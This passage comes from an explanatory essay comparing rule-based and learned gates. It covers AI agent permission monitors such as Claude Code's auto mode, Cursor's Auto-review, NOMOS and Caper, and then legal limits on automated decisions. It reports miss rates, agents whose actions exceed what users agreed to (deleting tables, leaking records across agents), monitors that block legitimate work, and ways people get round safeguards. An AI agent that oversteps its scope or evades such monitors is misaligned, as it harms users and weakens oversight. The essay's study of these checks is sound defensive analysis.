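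Error rates also depend on what people ask agents to do. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear scope or risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier never reviews edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed anything. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

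Ji and colleagues designed this as a stress test, so their result doesn't estimate the everyday miss rate. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. But their result does concern a weakness Anthropic had found in its own tests, which is difficulty working out how much a user has agreed to.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't update the 17% miss rate for well-meant actions that go too far.

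The company began making auto mode the default in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### People as the alternative

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August they were approving 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The percentages alone are weak evidence of that, though. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%.

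In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

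Testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have cut missed commands from 116 to 110, which is very little added protection for so many prompts.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers had little to lose by clicking "approve" because they were not working on their own projects. Developers may be more careful with a database their company depends on. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions, so people may review well enough when the decisions are few and large.

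The realistic alternative to the classifier was often no monitor, rather than an attentive reviewer, because a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

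Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, has a similar monitor called Auto-review. It handles only actions not already covered by a list of allowed commands or a sandbox (an isolated environment). Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

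Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks and leaves out routine actions that never reach the classifier, while Anthropic's 0.4% counts only mistaken blocks. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Cursor's monitor is ten times worse. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so their numbers show how often the monitor blocks actions but not how much harm it prevents.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the planted commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

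### The case for written rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, but a learned monitor may not. During testing, Gomes and McPeak looked for what they call "flapping", as when the classifier allows an action six times and blocks the identical action four times. They found that flapping usually meant the written policy was too vague, so they tightened it. Unlike a fixed rule, a learned monitor can also be persuaded to make the wrong decision. People can check a short rule before anyone depends on it, as engineers check the logic that shuts down equipment at a set pressure.

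Organisations write their policies in prose, which is hard for a program to enforce. For example, an airline's policy might include the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns such a policy into rules a program can enforce.

1. The compiler splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause with a condition from a fixed vocabulary, here "the cabin is basic economy", and with the tools it should restrict, here the one that changes flights.
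3. Ordinary code checks whether each candidate rule can work. For instance, the tool must exist and must accept the information that the condition refers to.
4. The compiler runs the language model five times and keeps the rules that most runs produce.

The finished gate makes each decision in microseconds without a language model. It relies only on facts from the user's messages and tool results, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a payment has no effect.

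In simulated airline customer service, 66.3% of the tool calls that changed something broke the policy when the agent had no gate, compared with 2.6% when it had one. In simulated retail customer service, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also completed more of its tasks with the gate. The violation rates cover only the policy clauses that the researchers encoded for scoring.

The compiler's checks were essential. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. The compiler had to repair or reject 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline because they had structural defects.

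Fixed rules are consistent even when they are wrong. Another rule looked sound but did the opposite of what its author intended. A telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

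Even correct rules can obstruct legitimate work. In a banking test without any attacks, the gate cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 79.2% to 70.8%. One rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or dealt with before. It blocked payments to an attacker, but it also kept the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only on the bill. In a test with a workplace chat system, a fix that ended successful attacks also reduced completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

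It is unclear whether a ban on learned models would cover these rules. A language model drafted them, but people wrote the policy, and each rule is stored with the policy sentence it came from so that a reviewer can compare the two. The automatic checks can't establish that the two mean the same thing, so a responsible person should read the rules before adopting them, as with a fitted scorecard.

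In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns rules from an agent's behaviour. It records the agent during a trial period that they assume is free of misuse, then derives readable limits on what each tool may receive and the order in which tools may be used. They argue that people can't write such limits by hand because they can't list every acceptable input, such as every destination an AI travel agent might look up. A strict ban on relying on learned models would forbid these policies, although an administrator can read and edit them.

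### What written rules miss

Developers often give coding agents security instructions in a plain-language file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined what share of these instructions Claude Code's built-in permission rules could enforce. An automated count found 16.6%, but human reviewers' labels supported a considerably lower figure. For example, the rules cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" because it depends on what a file contains, and they match only things like commands, file paths and web domains.

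Adding rules helps with some dangers but not others. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes actions with a recognisable warning sign, such as a command to erase an entire disk, from actions that are harmful only because of their purpose or destination. For example, an engineer may read a stored password to fix a fault, while a thief may use the same command to steal it.

Yang started with 170 existing rules, wrote an extra set for cloud systems, and tested both on 189 new cases. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) for comparison.

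| Kind of action | Existing rules | With extra rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| System monitoring | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| All 189 cases | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The extra rules did help where warning signs exist, raising accuracy on cloud accounts and passwords from 40% to 70%. On an older set of 630 cases, more like the ones the rules were written for, the rules alone were right 95.4% of the time, and no language model alone did better. Rules therefore do well against dangers their authors anticipated.

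Yang goes too far in concluding that rules cannot separate harmful actions from harmless ones that look the same, however many rules people write. If two commands are identical, a language model that receives only the command can't separate them either. The model's high scores suggest that most of the test cases did differ in ways it could read, such as where the data was going, but in too many ways for a list of patterns to cover. The evidence is also fairly limited, with about two dozen cases per category and one author's attempt at writing better rules.

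The information a monitor has can matter more than whether it is a learned model. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in the project determines whether that command deletes only temporary files or deletes the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless one that had the same request and command.

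| Monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE, mainly hand-written rules | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Language model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Same model, with a report of the command's effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers' system, Caper, produces the report in the last row by running each command in an isolated container and recording which files changed and what the command tried to send. Caper keeps the changes if the language model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. Without the report, the model prevented harm mainly by refusing harmless work along with harmful work.

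A hand-written rule could use the same report, for instance to block any command that deletes source files, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. Such a rule would block deletions even when the user had asked for them, so something still has to compare the command's effects with the user's request. Caper can't undo effects outside its container, so it cuts off network access while a command runs.

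### Harm that builds up over several steps

An agent with permission to read a customer database and to send email has everything it needs to leak customer records. Each step is innocent taken separately. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that ordinary permissions can't deal with this, because they allow or forbid each kind of action without regard to what came before. They propose policies that take the whole path into account:

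chance of a violation = policy(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

A permission list ignores the steps an AI system has already taken. Human approval doesn't remove the problem either. Those steps may already include a violation by the time a person is asked for approval, and a reviewer facing a long record under time pressure may simply approve.

The path may also run through more than one agent. In another of their examples, a bank has a barrier to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, but together they may breach the barrier, and only a monitor with access to both agents' records could detect the breach.

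This is a good argument against relying on permission lists, but not against hand-written rules. In a conceptual paper that reports no experiments, Kaptein and colleagues describe deterministic policies, which always give the same result for the same path. A person could write one, such as "if the agent has read customer records in this session, block email to outside addresses". This rule would also block an email that contained no customer data. To avoid that, the system would need some way to judge whether the text draws on the records, and simple pattern matching would miss a summary in new words.

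### Who is owed a reason

A lender owes a refused borrower the reasons for the refusal, but when a monitor blocks an AI agent, it is less clear whether the reasons should go to the agent, its user or an outside auditor.

Most of these monitors give the agent a reason because it helps the agent finish the task. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to run a database update that would also have deleted three tables. Caper blocked it and reported that the database was shrinking and had no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed. A gate built with NOMOS returns the rule and the policy clause behind it. These reasons have to be useful, but they needn't fully explain the decision.

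The user has a stronger claim, since the work and any damage are theirs. In auto mode, the user may not need to step in if the agent finds another route. A user who disagrees with a block has an unusually quick remedy, because they can usually tell the agent to go ahead. The exceptions are "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets outside, which the classifier should never approve. To do one of these things, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

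Users have less power when the company's safeguards restrict them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that check requests for help with hacking, some areas of biology, and a few other subjects. If one flags something, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the user gets a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Users can turn switching off, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

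In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for making some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible, in a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. Border police face the same trade-off when they consider publishing their screening criteria. Making the safeguards visible still seems worth these drawbacks, because otherwise a user could mistake a weaker model's answer for the best that Fable 5 can do. WinBuzzer (2026) noted that business customers have to consider such substitutions before they send sensitive work.

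Developers who build on the model get slightly more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes one field for the policy area, such as "cyber", and another for an explanation. The sample explanation only restates the area, saying that the request could enable cyber harm. Both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category. Under US credit law, the equivalent would be a lender citing an applicant's credit report without mentioning the late payments in it. Vagueness is easier to justify here than in most lending, because a more specific reason might help someone misuse the model.

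Users' means of appealing a block are weaker than the notice they get of it. They can report a mistake or, for requests through the developer interface, file an appeal form. Anthropic's statement said that these reports help it tune the classifiers, which may help later users more than the person whose work has stopped. Developers also pay for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those about biology. Anthropic charges for them to discourage mass attempts to get around the safeguards, and says that false positives are rare in the categories it bills. Elsewhere the company acknowledges that it draws the limits broadly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

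An auditor needs records more than explanations of single blocks. To estimate a monitor's error rates, an auditor has to know which actions it reviewed, what it decided, which version was running and what happened afterwards. Even a test of the main model requires some of these records. According to *Fallbacks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's evaluation software records which model produced each answer after a refusal. Without that record, testers could attribute the weaker fallback model's answers to Fable 5.

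Who keeps the records also matters. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of AI agents belonging to three organisations, with rules against acts such as theft and arson. When one organisation ran the central system honestly, the system prevented every crime. When that organisation cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against others. The researchers then gave every organisation a signed copy of the record and let each one check every action against the rules. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

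Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they tested, and all the agents used one company's model. The simulated rules were also simple enough for each organisation to apply separately and reach the same result. With a learned judge, organisations could get different verdicts from the same shared record unless they all ran the same frozen model under the same conditions. Even then, they could confirm only that the model had produced the verdict, and would need other evidence that the verdict was right.

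## The forms a bar can take, from notice to prohibition

Lawmakers have limited automated decisions in many ways, though few of the limits mention learned models. The table lists six forms, roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Form | What it forbids | How operators get round it | What can expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Refusing people without an explanation | Giving vague or convenient reasons | Rerunning the decision with the cited facts changed |
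| Ban on sole reliance | Decisions that involve no person | Having someone sign whatever the software recommends | Planting known errors among the reviewer's cases |
| Ban in one direction | Automated refusals, but not automated approvals | Rushing refusals past a reviewer | Records of time spent per case, and reversals on appeal |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Criteria that change without review | Writing vague criteria that a model has to interpret | Replaying old cases |
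| Rule-based minimum | Letting a learned model override a hand-written safeguard | Setting the safeguard so low that it never acts | Testing it with the model switched off |
| Prohibition for a purpose | Any use for that purpose | Adding token evidence of another kind | Inspecting what the decisions rest on |

The order is only rough, because a single word such as "solely" can make a prohibition weaker than a well-drafted duty to give reasons.

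### What an explanation must contain

US lenders have to disclose the principal factors behind a refusal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead entitles anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if they ask for it.

The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated CK's finances as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court handling the dispute, the information CK received even suggested a good credit rating.

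The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, clear enough to let CK contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty because its calculations are complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much their result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

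An operator can find changes that would have altered a decision by varying an input and running the model again, however opaque the model is. The duty to report such changes therefore doesn't exclude neural networks, but it leaves the operator some choice about which ones to report. If an applicant would have passed with either €400 more in monthly income or a different postcode, a company that would rather not discuss postcodes could mention only the income.

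Outright false explanations are easier to catch if someone independent can see the calculation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it had given CK on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The company objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that such a company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. EU countries may not make it a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

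That is a sensible way to check an explanation, but it can be slow. CK had won a final judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This covers decisions made by hand-written rules as well as learned models, as long as no person is involved. CK's right to an explanation also depended on the decision being fully automated, so a company has two reasons to put a person somewhere in the process.

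In the SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, because otherwise OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It also held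 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can violate even if nobody complains.

The SCHUFA test, unlike the limit on determinative scores in *Loomis*, depends on what usually happens to people with low scores, which a regulator can measure. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia, would be better than counting refusals, since a careful loan officer might refuse most low scorers for independent reasons. If approvals fall from 80% to 15% between two groups with nearly identical finances, the score is determining the outcome. The judgment sets no minimum size for this effect.

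The prohibition in Article 22 has broad exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. As a result, people often get human review only after a refusal, and only if they ask for it.

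The EU may soon widen the contract exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package to simplify digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also had doubts. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note the Council issued in April 2026, presented a compromise that would keep the prohibition but clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

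A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, explains that a company could automate such a decision even if a person could have made it. This would help online lenders, who could not plausibly claim that no person can assess a loan application. If several automated methods were equally effective, a company should use the least intrusive. The draft would also let companies refuse access requests if they can show that the requester has an abusive intention, such as to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". Companies might try to use this against people who want an explanation in order to sue, because the right to an explanation is part of the right of access.

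EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. That should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a final text.

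### Denials that only a clinician may make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers' software approve treatment but not "deny, delay, or modify" it on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions. Any software used in reviews must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. State regulators can inspect the software.

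The law treats the two mistakes differently because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without needed treatment. Insurers can still save time by automating the easy approvals.

Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits denials based solely on an AI algorithm. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Texas's SB 815 forbids using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", and lets the insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of such systems at any time. A doctor who reads an AI recommendation to deny treatment and adds another reason would probably satisfy Nebraska's law, but might still break Texas's.

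An insurer can comply with a requirement that doctors decide claims even if the doctors exercise little judgment. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payment. The list appears to have been a hand-written rule, so a ban on learned models would not have prevented these denials.

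Managers can also pressure reviewers to agree with a model. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions. But if staff risk discipline for departing from a prediction, it makes little difference that a person formally issues the denial.

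Appeals reveal only some of these mistakes. The health research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the prior authorisation denials by private Medicare plans in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the denials that were appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. Still, these figures suggest that a regulator should check a random sample of denials rather than wait for complaints.

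### Fixed criteria and rule-based minimums

A rule that criteria be fixed in advance, like the one the EU's Court of Justice applied to passenger data, prevents an operator from changing its standards unnoticed. An operator can weaken the rule by fixing only a vague phrase, such as "suspicious booking behaviour", and using a language model to apply it, because a new version of the model may classify the same booking differently. The operator should therefore record the model version as well as the text of the criteria. An inspector can then run a sample of old cases through the old and new versions and see which results differ.

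A rule-based minimum gives people more control over the outcome, because a hand-written rule always applies and the learned model can only add to it. For example, a hospital's software might refuse any prescription for more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, while a learned model flags other prescriptions that seem wrong for the patient. If the model fails, the dose limit still applies. The pressure trip around a learned controller works similarly.

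The minimum protects people only as well as the rule does. A limit of 40 grams would meet the requirement but protect almost nobody. Staff may also neglect a rule that rarely takes effect because the model usually catches the problem first. Testing with the model switched off shows how much protection the rule gives by itself.

### Predicting crimes from a profile

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI altogether. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Article 22 of the GDPR makes an exception for consent, but this ban does not. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, they may not use AI to pick out a man as a likely burglar from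 his age, address and debts, but they may use it to help assess his involvement after a witness has placed him at a burglary.

The word "solely" allows the same evasion as it does in data protection law. A police force could add one weak piece of evidence to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. An inspector would have to check whether the assessment would have been the same without that evidence. The ban also applies only to predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't cover forecasts of which streets will have burglaries.

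The AI Act's definition of AI leaves a further gap. A points table that a committee wrote from experience would probably fall outside the Act, even if it used the same traits as a banned model. The preamble bases the ban on the principle that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and scoring them with a hand-written table of those traits violates that principle just as much. For this purpose, banning the type of evidence would make more sense than banning the type of software.

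Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities, including the police forces most likely to want these predictions.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly concern other matters. The SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the deal reached in May set a timeline for the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the changes Parliament approved in June keep the law's main provisions and add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people. The Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

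### Whether reviewers correct the software

Bans on sole reliance and on automated refusals both rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green (2022) examined whether people can do this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule an algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because officials can point to the person in charge.

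Wrong suggestions from a model can mislead experts as well as lay people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment isolates the effect of a bad suggestion well, though its suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be.

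There is also evidence that reviewers can catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had made their software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including the call itself and the family's records, which probably helped them notice the errors.

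A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments and found similarly mixed results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly when making decisions. But when people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better still. This suggests that a reviewer is most useful when they have relevant knowledge that the model lacks, and least useful when they have only the model's inputs and are less skilled at interpreting them.

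How often a reviewer overrules the software is a poor measure of how good the review is. Suppose a reviewer sees 20,000 automated refusals and reverses 100, or 0.5%. The reviewer caught 80% of the mistakes if 125 of the refusals were mistaken, but only 10% if 1,000 were. The 93% approval rate among users of Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason.

An operator can resolve the ambiguity by planting cases where it knows the right answer. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. A health insurer could mix in requests that independent doctors have agreed are justified, each with a false recommendation to deny it, and count how many the reviewer approves. Green argues that agencies should have to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. That seems a reasonable condition for any bar that relies on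 a reviewer.

### Two gates in combination

Operators often combine gates, such as a rule with a model or a model with a reviewer. Suppose a hand-written rule misses 30% of dangerous cases and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, while a learned model misses 10% and wrongly blocks 1%. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the operator blocks every case that either gate flags, a dangerous case gets through only when both gates miss it, which happens 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the time. A harmless case gets through only when neither gate flags it, so the operator wrongly blocks 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98% of harmless cases. If the operator blocks only the cases that both gates flag, it stops 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of dangerous cases and misses 37%, but it wrongly blocks only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% of harmless ones.

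The table applies these rates to a million cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| Who must object | Dangerous cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 700 | 19,980 | 3% |
| The model | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Either | 970 | 29,770 | 3% |
| Both | 630 | 200 | 76% |

Which of these options is best depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a mistaken block. Using the model alone, rather than blocking only when both gates flag a case, stops 270 more dangerous cases but also 9,790 more harmless ones, or about 36 for each extra danger stopped. Blocking when either gate flags a case stops another 70 dangerous cases and another 19,780 harmless ones, or about 283 for each extra danger stopped. Requiring both gates to flag a case is therefore best if a missed danger is less than about 36 times as bad as a mistaken block, using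 the model alone is best between about 36 and 283 times, and blocking when either gate flags a case is best above that.

The two gates' errors are rarely independent. Some cases are hard for any gate, such as a drug courier whose booking looks just like a tourist's. Both gates may also rely on the same faulty record, or the model may have learned from decisions people made by following the rule. Someone trying to get through will also look for a way to defeat both.

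Let c be the share of dangerous cases that both gates miss, and d the share of harmless cases that both block.

| | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either objects | c | 3% − d |
| Both object | 40% − c | d |

If the model and the rule make independent errors, 3% of dangerous cases get past both, and 0.02% of harmless cases are blocked by both. If the rule misses every dangerous case that the model misses, the 3% rises to 10%. Blocking a case when either objects then misses as many dangerous cases as using the model alone, so the rule adds mistaken blocks and no protection. If the rule blocks every harmless case that the model blocks, the 0.02% rises to 1%. An operator who blocks only when both object then makes 50 times as many mistaken blocks as expected.

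In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were less likely to catch a dangerous command if auto mode had missed it. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they refused only 6.

The testers in that experiment did not see the model's verdicts. A reviewer who sees the verdict first may depend on it even more, as the radiologists did. An operator can reduce this dependence by asking for the reviewer's decision before showing them the model's, and by giving the reviewer different information. The operator should then measure the combined error rate directly, because multiplying the separate error rates will usually underestimate it.

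### Choosing a form

The choice should start with which error is worse. If mistaken refusals are worse, the operator can automate approvals and leave refusals to people, as California does. If missed dangers are worse, it makes sense to let a model stop something but never cancel a stop that a rule requires.

The right safeguard also depends on whether the mistake can be undone. A lender can reconsider an application next week, so clear reasons and a quick appeal may be enough. But an appeal does little for a patient whose condition worsens while they wait, so the safeguard has to work before the refusal takes effect.

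A bar also needs something to replace or restrain the model. If people can write a rule that catches most of the danger, that rule can serve as a minimum safeguard. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where they can't write such a rule, it is better to require statistical evidence about the model and to limit what the model can do.

Finally, the criteria must be understandable to whoever needs to be able to contest the outcome. That may be the person refused, a judge who can see secret material, or an engineer who certifies a machine. The table applies these considerations to some of the gates discussed so far.

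| Gate | Worse error | Can it be undone? | Usable rule? | Who must be able to contest it? | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Depends on the loan | Usually | Yes, a scorecard | Applicant | Duty to give tested reasons |
| Refusing medical treatment | Mistaken refusal | Often not | For some treatments | Patient and their doctor | Ban on automated refusals |
| Selecting air passengers for checks | Missed danger, though false hits are far more common | A false hit usually can | In part | Judge, and the traveller as far as security allows | Criteria fixed in advance, with tested human review |
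| Shutting down a pressure vessel | Missed danger | No | Yes | Safety inspector | Rule-based minimum |
| Letting an AI agent delete files | Mistaken deletion | Only with a backup | In part | User | Rule-based minimum, with a learned monitor above it |

Bail is harder to place among these forms because mistakes in either direction cause harm that can't be fully undone. Someone wrongly held can lose a job or a home, and someone wrongly released may seriously hurt another person. Courts could use a simple rule, since a short table predicts missed court dates about as well as a complex model, and the defendant must be able to contest the result. But a legislature has to decide openly how many people a court should hold to prevent one violent crime. Error rates can't settle that question, and if the legislature doesn't, it will be left to whoever sets the cut-off score.
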